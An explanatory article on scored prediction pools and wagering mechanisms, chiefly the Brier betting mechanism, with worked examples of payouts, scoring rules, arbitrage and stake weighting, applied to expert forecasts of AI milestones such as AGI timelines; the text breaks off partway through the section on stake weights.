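# Scored prediction pools for expert forecasts of AI milestones: payouts, weights and what they show about timelines

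## What is a scored prediction pool, and what makes a forecast well calibrated?

A scored prediction pool is a one-shot scheme for collecting forecasts. Each participant states a probability for a future event, such as an AI system passing a certain test by December, and puts up a stake, the most money they are willing to lose. Once the outcome is known, the organiser redistributes all the stakes, giving more to those whose probabilities were closer to what happened. Economists and computer scientists call such schemes wagering mechanisms. The standard design is the Brier betting mechanism from *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014). It determines each participant's gain or loss by comparing their score with the pool's average.

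AI is an appealing subject for a pool because experts disagree so much about it. People with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A stake gives them a reason to think harder about who is right. But nobody seems to have run a staked pool among AI experts, so the evidence on AI forecasts comes from surveys, tournaments, expert panels and individual bets.

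### Four ways of collecting forecasts

Respondents to an unpaid survey earn nothing for an accurate forecast, so their only reasons to think carefully are conscience and curiosity. But such surveys are cheap to run, can include people who would never gamble, and can cover questions whose answers nobody will ever be able to check.

In a prize tournament, a sponsor provides a prize fund, which entrants share according to how accurately they forecast a batch of questions. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains how this works on one large online platform. Each entrant gets a "Peer score" on every question, which measures how much better they did than the other entrants, and their share of the fund is proportional to the square of their total. An entrant with a negative total wins nothing but loses no money.

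Traders in a prediction market don't state probabilities. They buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if the event happens, and an observer reads a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. Trading runs over weeks or months, so participants see the price move and learn from it. Lambert and colleagues list several problems with these markets. A trader whose belief is close to the current price has little reason to trade, a well-informed trader without much money cannot move the price, and a trader in a small market may find nobody to take the other side. Some traders also do best by withholding what they know.

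Each entrant in a prediction pool states a probability, which expresses their belief, and a stake, which sets how much money they risk. Someone with little money can therefore still state exactly what they think. The idea descends from parimutuel betting at racetracks, where everyone's money goes into one pot and the people who backed the winner divide it. Racetrack bettors pick a horse without stating a probability, though, and their best bet depends on what everyone else is betting. Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, see the appeal of the one-shot format mainly in its simplicity, and describe it as suited to people who "agree to disagree" and will not change their minds on seeing what others think. The organiser needs no prize money, because the bad forecasters pay the good ones. But a pool cannot promise that no entrant will lose money, as a sponsor who funds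 the prizes can.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so a single event that fails to happen after a 70% forecast is almost no evidence about the forecaster's skill.

Miscalibration is easy to find by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

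A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Suppose 50 of 100 yes/no questions about AI benchmarks turn out yes. Ana answers 50% to every question. Ben answers 90% to 50 of the questions, of which 45 turn out yes, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 turn out yes. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts separate the questions likely to turn out yes from those likely to turn out no.

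The difference between them is sharpness, which is how closely forecasts concentrate near 0% and 100% or, for a quantity, within a narrow range. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) propose that forecasters should be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated. They support this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. One forecaster knew the current state of the simulated weather and used it perfectly, another gave the long-run average every day, and two more issued forecasts with built-in distortions. All four passed a common check of calibration, which requires a tenth of the outcomes to fall in each tenth of the forecaster's stated probability distribution.

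So a forecaster may have a good calibration chart because of expertise or just from repeating historical averages. Calibration is even harder to judge for AI forecasts, because there are often too few resolved forecasts (ones whose outcome somebody has settled under the question's rules) to draw the chart. Sarma and colleagues count this shortage among the field's main weaknesses.

### Scoring rules that pay for honesty

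A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if reporting their true belief gives a forecaster the highest possible expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one.

The most familiar strictly proper rule is the Brier score. Brier worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau and worried that forecasters were "playing the system", choosing forecasts for the sake of the score. In the form that pools use, the score is 1 − (x − q)², where q is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Higher is better. (Brier's own version added up squared errors over both outcomes, so it ran from 0 for perfection to 2 for the worst possible forecast.)

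Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 0.7 and reports q. Then:

Expected Brier score = 0.7 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.3 × [1 − q²] = 0.79 − (q − 0.7)²

The last term penalizes any departure from 0.7 and is zero only at q = 0.7. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.7 therefore gets the highest possible expected score, 0.79.

Paying by absolute error instead, with a score of 1 − |x − q|, rewards exaggeration, even though it sounds fair to pay people the probability they gave to whatever happened. For someone who is 70% sure, the expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when they claim to be certain. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that the best report is always 0 or 1 for any belief other than exactly one half. In Metaculus's example of a fair die, the honest chance of a six is about 17%, but under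 this rule a report of 5% earns 0.80 on average and the honest report only 0.72.

Squaring the error changes which forecast earns the best expected score. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, report that squared error elicits the mean of a forecaster's belief, while absolute error elicits the median. For an event that either happens (1) or does not (0), a belief of 0.7 has a mean of 0.7 but a median of 1, so absolute error rewards a forecaster for reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

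The logarithmic score is the other widely used strictly proper rule. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a correct forecast of 100% scores 0 and any other forecast scores lower. Here is what a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 can expect under all three rules.

| Reported probability | Brier score | Absolute-error score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
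| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.790 | 0.580 | −0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.660 | −0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.706 | 0.696 | −1.389 |
| 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.700 | minus infinity |

A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and no run of later successes can make up for it. Less extreme forecasts can also risk a large loss for a small gain. By Metaculus' figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to a forecaster's score if they are right and subtracts 2.3 if they are wrong. The platform accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions, so the possible loss is finite.

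The two rules can penalize overconfidence very differently. Suppose Cleo sorts the 100 benchmark questions exactly as Ben does, but says 99% and 1% where he says 90% and 10%. Her average Brier score is only slightly worse than his, at 0.902 against 0.910, but her average logarithmic score is much worse, at −0.47 against −0.33. Anyone who cares about the difference between a 1% and a 10% chance of disaster therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. A pool has a stronger reason to avoid it, because its penalty can be infinite and no finite stake can cover that. The family of pools that Chen and colleagues describe, which includes the Brier betting mechanism, requires a score between 0 and 1.

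Proper rules can reward research as well as honesty. Ana, who gives every question a 50% probability, expects a Brier score of 0.75. If a week of reading gave her good reason to move to 90% on half the questions and 10% on the rest, her expected score would rise to 0.91. Wang and Yu prove that under a proper rule better information never lowers a forecaster's expected score. The gain may still be too small to justify the week of reading.

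The guarantee of honesty applies to people who want to maximise their expected score, or their expected money if the score pays money; someone who hates losing may report a probability they don't believe. A raw score also means little without a comparison. Anyone can get a Brier score of 0.75 on the scale used here by saying 50% to everything. Brier's paper gives an example of ten rain forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.79, and the actual forecaster scored about 0.90. The same 0.90 might be poor on a different set of questions, so Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores across sets that differ in how predictable they are.

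### Scoring the forecast of a date

Many AI forecasts are about the year something will happen. For example, in spring 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked when most of its panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. LEAP repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did happen by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

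The simplest way to score such an answer is to split it into yes/no questions. Someone with those views would give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100, because each conditional figure is multiplied by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. (2050 is the year most likely to appear in a headline, but this person thinks AGI will probably not have arrived by then.) Suppose the panel agrees in 2045 that AGI has arrived. The answer for 2039 is then no and the other three are yes, so the four Brier scores are 0.96, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96, and their average is 0.85.

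The choice of years is arbitrary, and it gives the forecaster no reason to consider whether 2052 is more likely than 2063. The continuous ranked probability score removes the choice by treating every possible date as a threshold and adding up the squared errors. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is proper, and that it equals the error in years when a forecaster names a single year. The score is awkward for AI milestones because a forecaster may leave, say, a 20% chance on "never". If the event then happens, the squared errors add up without limit, so the organiser has to stop counting at a fixed date such as 2100.

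The logarithmic score can also be used for dates, by applying it to the height of the forecaster's probability curve on the date when the event occurs. Probability placed on nearby dates gets no credit, so a curve that peaks one year from the true date may score as badly as one that peaks thirty years away, if both are equally low on the true date. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. Metaculus scores date questions this way, after adding a small constant to every curve so that no score becomes extremely low.

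Some surveys ask only for a few percentiles. LEAP, for example, asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Absolute error is a bad rule for scoring probabilities, but it is the right one for the 50th percentile, because forecasters minimize their expected error by giving their median year. The 25th percentile needs a lopsided version that penalizes each year too late three times as much as each year too early.

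### Three kinds of AI milestone

All of these rules need an outcome, and AI milestones differ a great deal in how readily they supply one.

Some forecasts can be checked quickly. METR, a research group, measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. The same LEAP survey asked how long a task models would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from a baseline of 1.5. An organiser can settle that question within months by looking up a number, and a few dozen questions like it would begin to show which forecasters are well calibrated.

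Other questions can be checked, but only after a long wait. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of U.S. ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide by 2030, and the median expert said 20%. Settling this means waiting for the trip counts. When a question asks for a date, nobody knows in advance how long it will take to settle, and it may be sooner than expected. Asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at the same 80% success rate, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, about double the baseline.

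The hardest milestones depend on judgement, and "AGI exists" is the standard example. LEAP's careful definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Somebody still has to decide when a system meets that definition. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement over AGI dates to differing definitions, but they find that much disagreement remains when the definition is held fixed.

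LEAP settles the matter by a vote of its panellists. This gives the organisers an answer they can score, but it also changes the question. An earlier LEAP item asked whether the average panellist would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 40% likely, but expects the panel to recognise it only half the time, should put 20% on "rapid". The blogger titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably missed this and answered about AI progress itself, because the question was long and included no reminder. The LEAP team corrected its report's wording, defended its preference for questions it can score, and maintained that the main findings stand. titotal would rather ask people directly how likely rapid progress is, and include scoreable questions alongside. That would make the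 survey easier to interpret, but a pool could pay out only on the scoreable questions.

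## How does a pool pay forecasters out of their own stakes?

The Brier betting mechanism is a modified version of parimutuel betting, in which the people who backed the winner share the pot in proportion to their bets.

Suppose three people want to bet on whether an AI system will reach some milestone by December. Dev thinks the chance is 90% and has $50 to stake. Eva thinks it is 60% and has $30, and Finn thinks it is 50% and has $20.

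### What racetrack betting fails to elicit

Under parimutuel rules, each of them can only bet yes or no. Say Dev bets yes and Finn bets no. Eva thinks yes has a 60% chance. If she joins Dev, there will be $80 on yes, and her $30 will return $37.50 if the milestone is met, which is worth $22.50 on average. If she joins Finn, her $30 will return $60 if the milestone is missed, which is worth $24 on average. Both averages are below $30, so she would do best to stay out. If she does bet, she should bet no, even though she thinks yes is more likely.

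If Dev had bet no and Finn yes, Eva's better bet would have been yes, and it would have been profitable. So her best choice depends on bets she can't see. Lambert and colleagues' main complaint about parimutuel betting is that nobody has a bet that is best whatever the others do, so an observer can't infer from a bet which outcome the bettor thinks more likely.

Even if they bet sincerely, Dev at 90% and Eva at 60% would both bet yes, so the organiser could not tell their opinions apart. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, add that the format fails when everyone agrees that one outcome is much more likely, and that it does not suit quantities such as dates. Both faults matter for AI milestones, because specialists may all favour the same outcome and the question is often when a milestone will be reached.

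### Two changes to the racetrack rules

Eva's difficulty is that each winner gets less when more money is on the winning side. Lambert and colleagues remove it by multiplying every gain and loss by the fraction of the pot that the winners put in. Suppose Dev and Eva bet yes, Finn bets no and the AI system reaches the milestone. Under racetrack rules, Dev would gain $12.50, Eva would gain $7.50 and Finn would lose $20. The winners put in 80% of the pot, so under the new rule Dev gains $10, Eva gains $6 and Finn loses $16. If the system misses the milestone, the winning fraction is 20%, so Dev loses $10, Eva loses $6 and Finn gains $16.

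If Eva bets yes, she now stands to win or lose $6. That is a good bet for anyone who thinks yes is more likely than no. Different bets by Dev and Finn would change the amount, but her possible gain and loss would still be equal, so she no longer needs to guess what they will do.

The other change lets people state probabilities. In the racetrack rules a bettor is either right, which counts as 1, or wrong, which counts as 0. Lambert and colleagues replace this with a proper score between 0 and 1, and their preferred choice is the Brier score, 1 minus the squared error. The result is the Brier betting mechanism:

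Net payout = stake × (own score − stake-weighted average score)

The average includes the participant's own score and weights each score by the stake behind it. Here is what happens to Dev, Eva and Finn if they all report honestly.

| | Forecast | Stake | Score if reached | Net payout if reached | Score if missed | Net payout if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 0.9 | $50 | 0.99 | +$4.65 | 0.19 | −$12.35 |
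| Eva | 0.6 | $30 | 0.84 | −$1.71 | 0.64 | +$6.09 |
| Finn | 0.5 | $20 | 0.75 | −$2.94 | 0.75 | +$6.26 |
| Average or total | | $100 | 0.897 | $0 | 0.437 | $0 |

For example, if the system reaches the milestone, Dev beats the average by 0.093, so his payout is 0.093 times his $50 stake, or $4.65. The payouts add up to zero whether or not it does, so the organiser neither pays nor earns anything.

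Working pair by pair gives the same payouts. In any pair, the person with the larger error pays the other the product of their stakes, divided by the total staked and multiplied by the difference between their squared errors. Two people with the same forecast therefore pay each other nothing. If the system reaches the milestone, Eva pays Dev $2.25, and Finn pays Dev $2.40 and Eva $0.54, which gives the totals in the table.

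All three expect to profit. Dev, who believes the chance is 90%, expects to gain $2.95, while Eva expects $1.41 and Finn $1.66. They can't all be right, since the payouts sum to zero. If the true chance is 70%, Eva gains $0.63 on average, while Dev loses $0.45 and Finn $0.18. Eva's forecast is 10 percentage points from the true chance, and the other two are 20 points away.

If Dev exaggerated by claiming to be certain, his expected gain would fall from $2.95 to $2.70. The expected loss from misreporting is the square of the gap between the probability a forecaster states and the one they believe, times their stake, times the other forecasters' share of the pot. For Dev, that is 0.01 × $50 × 0.5, or $0.25. This loss doesn't depend on what the others forecast, so he can report honestly without considering them.

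### Properties of the mechanism

Lambert and colleagues show that the mechanism has several properties that an organiser would want, besides honesty and paying for itself.

The payout rule is anonymous, meaning that payouts depend only on the forecasts and stakes, not on who made them. It is also proportional, meaning that a participant's expected payout rises as their own forecast gets closer to the true probability and falls as anyone else's forecast gets closer to it.

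Using fake identities doesn't increase a forecaster's payout. If Dev entered as two people with $25 each and the same forecast, each would gain $2.325 when the system reached the milestone, for the same total of $4.65. Nobody else's payout would change. Computer scientists call this property sybilproofness, and it matters most in an online pool that anyone can join.

Finally, the mechanism is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every stake by ten multiplies every payout by ten, so it makes no difference whether people stake dollars or cents.

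Paying forecasters out of their own stakes can reveal their private forecasts. When payouts always sum to zero, all the other participants can combine their results to work out what the remaining one won or lost, as *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out. Eva and Finn lost $4.65 between them, so they know that Dev gained exactly that. If they also know his stake, they can work out that he forecast 90%. An AI researcher whose private forecast would embarrass their employer might hesitate to join. The paper proves that no pool whose payouts always sum to zero can prevent this, unless people's payouts stop depending on what they forecast. It proposes adding random noise to the payouts and letting the pool balance only on average, so the organiser may gain or lose money in any single round.

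### Why essentially no other mechanism will do

In their main theorem, Lambert and colleagues prove that the formula above is nearly the only one with these properties. They consider every way of dividing the pot in which shares are never negative, add up to one and vary smoothly with the forecasts. If such a rule is anonymous, proportional, sybilproof and homogeneous, it must be the Brier betting mechanism, possibly with all net payouts multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. With a constant of one half, Dev would gain $2.325 instead of $4.65. The natural choice is 1, because a smaller constant just returns part of everyone's stake regardless of accuracy.

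The proof first shows that the score must be squared error. Proportionality requires a forecast's expected score to depend only on its distance from the true probability, so forecasts 10 points too high and 10 points too low must have the same expected score. Every smooth proper score has a slope equal to the gap between outcome and forecast, multiplied by a weight that may vary with the forecast. Errors in both directions score equally only if that weight is constant, and a constant weight gives squared error.

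The next step assumes that everyone stakes the same amount. Eva must expect her largest share of the pot when she reports honestly. Of all the reports Dev could make, the one that matches the true probability should leave Eva with the smallest share. These conditions must hold whatever the other forecasts are, which is possible only if each share is a sum of terms, one per person, each involving only that person's forecast. Each term must then be a squared error. Anonymity makes the terms alike for everyone, and the requirement that shares add up to one fixes their relative size.

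The result for equal stakes extends to unequal ones if we treat Dev as 50 people who stake $1 each and all say 90%. Because the rule is sybilproof, Dev must receive the same total as those 50 people, which that result determines. Stakes that are not whole dollars need smaller and smaller units, and because the rule is homogeneous, the constant does not change with the size of the pot.

How much the theorem should persuade an organiser depends mostly on whether they accept the strong form of proportionality, which treats 1% and 11% as equally good forecasts of an event whose true chance is 6%. Someone who runs a pool on AI catastrophes may not want that, because the first forecast is a sixth of the true chance and the second is less than twice the true chance. Lambert and colleagues prove a second theorem for such cases, using a weaker form of proportionality. It requires only that moving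 a forecast to the true probability helps its owner and hurts the others. The organiser can then use any smooth proper score that stays between 0 and 1.

The formula also works for dates if the organiser uses a score suited to them. To collect median forecasts, for instance, Lambert and colleagues (2008) use a score of 1 minus the error divided by the length of the permitted range. Suppose two people each stake $50 on a milestone that must fall between 2030 and 2100, one saying 2035 and the other 2060, and it happens in 2042. Their errors are 7 and 18 years, so the first person wins $3.93 from the second. The payment is small because the range is 70 years long and the forecasts differ by only 25. Lambert and colleagues suggest using some participants' forecasts to choose a narrower scale for the others, but that variant is not sybilproof.

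### Kilgour and Gerchak's earlier scheme

Comparing forecasters with each other is an older idea than the Brier betting mechanism. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes paying each forecaster their own score minus the average score of all the others. This rule rewards honest forecasts and is self-financing, and an organiser with a fixed survey budget can add a subsidy for each forecaster. But forecasters can't set their own stakes, so they must all accept the same possible loss.

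When everyone in the Brier betting mechanism stakes the same amount, the two schemes differ only by a factor of (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of participants. The factor appears because the Brier mechanism includes a forecaster's own score in the average. If it left that score out, people could profit by using false names.

Suppose Kilgour and Gerchak's scheme pays $100 for each full point of difference in scores. With one entry, Dev expects to gain $12.50 by his own beliefs. If he enters the same forecast again under another name, he expects to gain $16.67 in total. He also takes a larger risk, but the scheme has no stakes to limit that risk or make him pay for the extra entry. In the Brier mechanism, he can split his $50 among as many names as he likes, but he must stake more money to have more influence on the payouts.

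Johnstone (2007), in *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, compares Kilgour and Gerchak's forecasters to gamblers who follow the Kelly rule, choosing bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. His version of the scoring rule allows unequal stakes but, according to Lambert and colleagues, no longer guarantees honest reports.

### Most of the money never moves

If Dev forecasts 90% and the system misses the milestone, he loses $12.35 of the $50 he staked, even though his forecast was badly wrong. If the system reaches the milestone, less than 5% of the pot changes hands.

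This is typical. A forecast of 50% scores 0.75 whatever happens, so Finn could never lose more than a quarter of his stake, even if everyone else's forecast were perfect. In a pool on a yes/no question, anyone who reports something other than 0% or 100% is sure to get part of their stake back. Nobody can win more than they staked, whereas a bet on a long shot at a racetrack can pay many times the amount risked.

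Chen and colleagues, in their work on randomized pools, object that such a stake hardly serves as a budget. In *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017) explain the problem in economic terms, noting that people still have money left that they would gladly bet against each other. Dev will have at least $37.65 after the pool pays out, and Finn will have at least $17.06. Finn could sell Dev, for 70 cents, a promise to pay $1 if the system reaches the milestone. By their own beliefs, each would expect to gain 20 cents.

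Freeman and colleagues also proved that no pool with non-random payouts can eliminate such side bets while rewarding honest forecasts, financing itself and being worth joining. Their own auction nearly eliminates them. *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Mechanism* (Freeman and Pennock, 2018) examines a different compromise, in which a proxy places the best racetrack bet for each participant given everyone else's bets. This leaves no room for side bets, but people can sometimes gain by lying. In simulations on data from real forecasting contests, those opportunities were rare and the gains were tiny.

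Random payouts avoid the impossibility result. Chen and colleagues convert each person's payout into a chance of winning the whole pool in a lottery. If the system reaches the milestone, Dev, who would have received his $50 back plus $4.65, gets a 54.65% chance of winning the entire $100. Eva's chance is 28.29% and Finn's is 17.06%. Average payouts are the same as before, so anyone who cares only about the average still does best by reporting honestly. But everyone except the winner loses their whole stake, and the winner may be the worst forecaster. Chen and colleagues suggest running the lottery only some of the time and using the ordinary mechanism otherwise. Even so, many experts would probably dislike losing $50 in a draw after their 90% forecast came true.

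A sponsor can raise the rewards more simply by adding money. One of the two ways Lambert and colleagues describe is to enlarge the pot, which participants then divide in the same proportions. With an extra $100, Dev would gain $59.30, Eva $26.58 and Finn $14.12 if the system reached the milestone. All three would also gain if it missed. The prospect of gaining either way will attract people, including those who know nothing about the subject.

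Alternatively, the sponsor can enter the pool with their own forecast and stake. Participants then win the sponsor's money only by being more accurate than the sponsor. This should suit a pool of AI experts better, since it pays for knowledge rather than participation. However, the sponsor needs a sensible starting forecast, and if the sponsor is the best-informed participant, they will take money from the experts.

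### When participants learn from each other's bets

The honesty guarantee assumes what economists call immutable beliefs: Dev would still say 90% if he learned that Eva and Finn disagreed.

Without an assumption like immutable beliefs, it is hard to explain why anyone joins a pool. Under Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem, people should refuse any bet whose payouts sum to zero if they start from the same beliefs, differ only in their private information, and all know each other to be rational. Another person's willingness to take the other side suggests that the bet is a bad one. People bet anyway because they are overconfident, start from different assumptions or enjoy it. Experts who have argued about AI timelines for years without converging are probably closer to having immutable beliefs than to being the theorem's perfectly rational bettors.

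Lambert and colleagues also analyse participants who learn from each other and who join partly for fun. These participants report probabilities slightly different from the ones they believe, because a person's forecast affects their payout more when other people have staked more. If large stakes tend to go with one outcome, a participant can raise their expected payout by giving that outcome a slightly higher probability than they believe it has.

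The paper's example has three participants and a yes/no event that everyone initially thinks is 50% likely. The first knows nothing, plays for entertainment and stakes the minimum of $1. The third knows the outcome and stakes the maximum of $10. The second receives a clue. If the outcome is yes, the clue always points to yes. If the outcome is no, the clue points to no half the time and to yes the other half. When the clue points to no, the second participant knows the answer and stakes $10. When it points to yes, they are unsure and stay out because they expect to lose to the third participant.

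So the pot is $21 only when the outcome is no. The first participant can't see the pot but can reason about it. There are three cases:

- With probability 1/2 the outcome is yes and the pot is $11. Other people own 10/11 of it.
- With probability 1/4 the outcome is no and the pot is $11. Other people again own 10/11.
- With probability 1/4 the outcome is no and the pot is $21. Other people own 20/21.

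The first participant's forecast affects their payout in proportion to the fraction that other people own. Multiplying each case's probability by that fraction gives yes a total weight of about 0.455, out of 0.920 for all three cases. The participant therefore does best by reporting 42/85, or about 49.4%, even though they believe the probability is 50%.

That bias is too small to matter. Lambert and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed the participant's expected share of the pot divided by one minus that share. In this example the limit is about 9 percentage points, and the actual bias is 0.6 points. If stakes stay within fixed limits, the largest possible bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of participants. With equal stakes it is at most 11 points for 10 people and 1 point for 100. The bias disappears if the amounts people stake are unrelated to the outcome, even if some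 participants are much better informed than others.

The theorem is of little help to a small panel in which one person supplies half the money, though, because its limit on the bias is then 100 percentage points. The organiser could cap stakes. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) removes the bias altogether by comparing each participant only with the others, so that the pot's total no longer affects anyone's best forecast. Its payouts also encourage graded stakes instead of all-or-nothing ones. However, the organiser may have to cover a loss, up to a fixed limit.

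### Profit without risk

*Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014) describes another flaw in the Brier betting mechanism. Whenever the other forecasters disagree with each other, a newcomer can make a profit whatever the outcome.

Suppose two people stake $100 each on forecasts of the same event, one at 20% and the other at 80%, and a third person stakes $100 on 50%. If the event happens, their scores are 0.36, 0.96 and 0.75, and the average is 0.69. The third person beats the average by 0.06 and gains $6. If the event does not happen, the first two scores swap and the third person still gains $6, so they make a certain 6% profit even if they know nothing about the question.

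The profit comes from squaring the errors. A forecast halfway between two others always has a smaller squared error than those two have on average. In general, the risk-free forecast is the average of everyone else's forecasts, weighted by stake, and its profit grows with the spread of those forecasts. Forecasts near that average are also safe, and in this example any forecast between about 41.7% and 58.3% cannot lose money.

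This does not undermine honest reporting. If Finn in the earlier example learned what Dev and Eva had said, he could report 78.75% and make a certain profit of $0.34. But he believes the chance is 50%, so by his own estimate an honest report would earn him $1.66 on average. Only someone with no opinion, or a strong dislike of risk, would prefer the certain profit. In a one-shot pool with sealed forecasts, nobody knows exactly what the average is.

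Forecasters may still be able to guess where the middle of the pool will be. Surveys such as LEAP publish the spread of expert opinion on many AI questions, so a person with no knowledge of AI could join a public pool and submit a forecast near the middle. They would win money without adding any information, since the organiser could have computed the average anyway. The wide disagreement among AI experts would make this more profitable. It is a minor worry in a pool of a dozen invited researchers.

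Chen, Devanur and colleagues propose fixing this by changing what each person's score is compared with. In the Brier mechanism, it is in effect compared with the average of the other participants' scores. In a no-arbitrage mechanism, it is compared with the score of a single forecast that combines theirs, for example their stake-weighted average. The newcomer who says 50% is then compared with a forecast of 50% and gains nothing.

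If the event happens, the person who said 80% gains $25.50 under the new rule instead of $27, and the person who said 20% loses $34.50 instead of $33. The payouts now add up to −$9, and the organiser keeps the $9. With this way of combining forecasts, the organiser keeps the same amount whether or not the event happens, and keeps nothing if everyone agrees. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, and still gain nothing by using fake identities. For Dev, Eva and Finn, the organiser's share would be $1.08 out of $100. The organiser could put this fee on disagreement towards the next pool.

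The mechanism also loses a property called normality, under which your expected payout falls when you think a rival's forecast has improved. Suppose three people with equal stakes forecast 10%, 40% and 70%, and the middle person believes their own forecast. The other two forecasts average 40%, so the middle person is scored against a forecast identical to their own and gains nothing. Now suppose the first person changes from 10% to 40%. The middle person thinks this new forecast is exactly right, but the average of the other two rises to 55%, so the middle person now expects to gain 1.5% of their stake. Under the Brier betting mechanism, the same change would have cut their expected gain from 6% to 3%.

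Chen, Devanur and colleagues prove that an organiser cannot avoid this choice. If payouts change continuously with forecasts, nobody loses money when everyone agrees, and normality holds, then a participant can guarantee a profit by forecasting within some range whenever the others disagree with one another. Luo and colleagues found the same conflict twelve years later. One version of their mechanism keeps normality but allows riskless profit, and the other rules out riskless profit but loses normality.

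## How should stakes and stated certainty set each forecaster's weight?

A combined forecast is useful only before the outcome is known, so the organiser has to decide how much to trust each participant before seeing any scores. Dev, Eva and Finn forecast 90%, 60% and 50%, which gives a plain average of about 67%. Weighting each forecast by its stake raises the average to 73%, because Dev put up half the pot. The weighted average is better only if Dev staked more because he knew more.

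### Extreme forecasts, self-ratings and money

Suppose two more people turn up. Gwen has run the AI system on practice versions of the test and found that it passes about half the time, so she says 50% and is very sure of that figure. Ivan has read one enthusiastic article and says 95%.

An organiser who gives more weight to extreme probabilities will favour Ivan. This is partly reasonable, because a forecaster who believes 95% expects a Brier score of about 0.95, while one who believes 50% expects only 0.75. Those expectations would be right on average if everyone were well calibrated, but experts are often overconfident. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts that 526 experts had made about quantities in their own fields. The true values clustered at the far ends of the experts' probability distributions,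 where few of them should have fallen.

The organiser could instead ask people how sure they are. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data in which people gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, and it treated a narrow range as a sign of confidence. If Gwen answered 45% to 55% and Ivan answered 50% to 99%, this method would give Gwen more weight. However, the system will either pass or fail, and neither result can show that Gwen's range was too narrow. Forecasters also stake nothing on a self-rating, so Ivan could claim a range of 94% to 96% to gain more influence.

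A stake makes that kind of bluff expensive, at least for people who would miss the money. But Dev may have staked $50 because he is well informed, rich or fond of gambling, and the organiser can't tell which.

A rich participant can also buy influence cheaply. Suppose Hal believes the chance is 50%, but his employer would like the published forecast to be low. He joins Dev, Eva and Finn with a stake of $1,000 and reports 5%. The stake-weighted average falls to 11%, whereas an honest report would have left it at 52%. Under the Brier betting mechanism, the lie lowers Hal's expected payout by only about $18, because the other three staked just $100 in total, which limits how much he can win or lose. The mechanism gives Hal a reason to be honest if he cares only about his payout, but it wasn't designed to protect the average.

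### Why the Brier betting mechanism leads to all-or-nothing stakes

Even if everyone were honest and equally rich, stakes in the Brier betting mechanism would make poor weights. Its payout formula can be rearranged as follows:

Net payout = w × W/(w + W) × (s − b)

Here w is the participant's stake, W is the others' total stake, s is the participant's score and b is the stake-weighted average of the others' scores. The last bracket is the participant's advantage over the rest of the pool.

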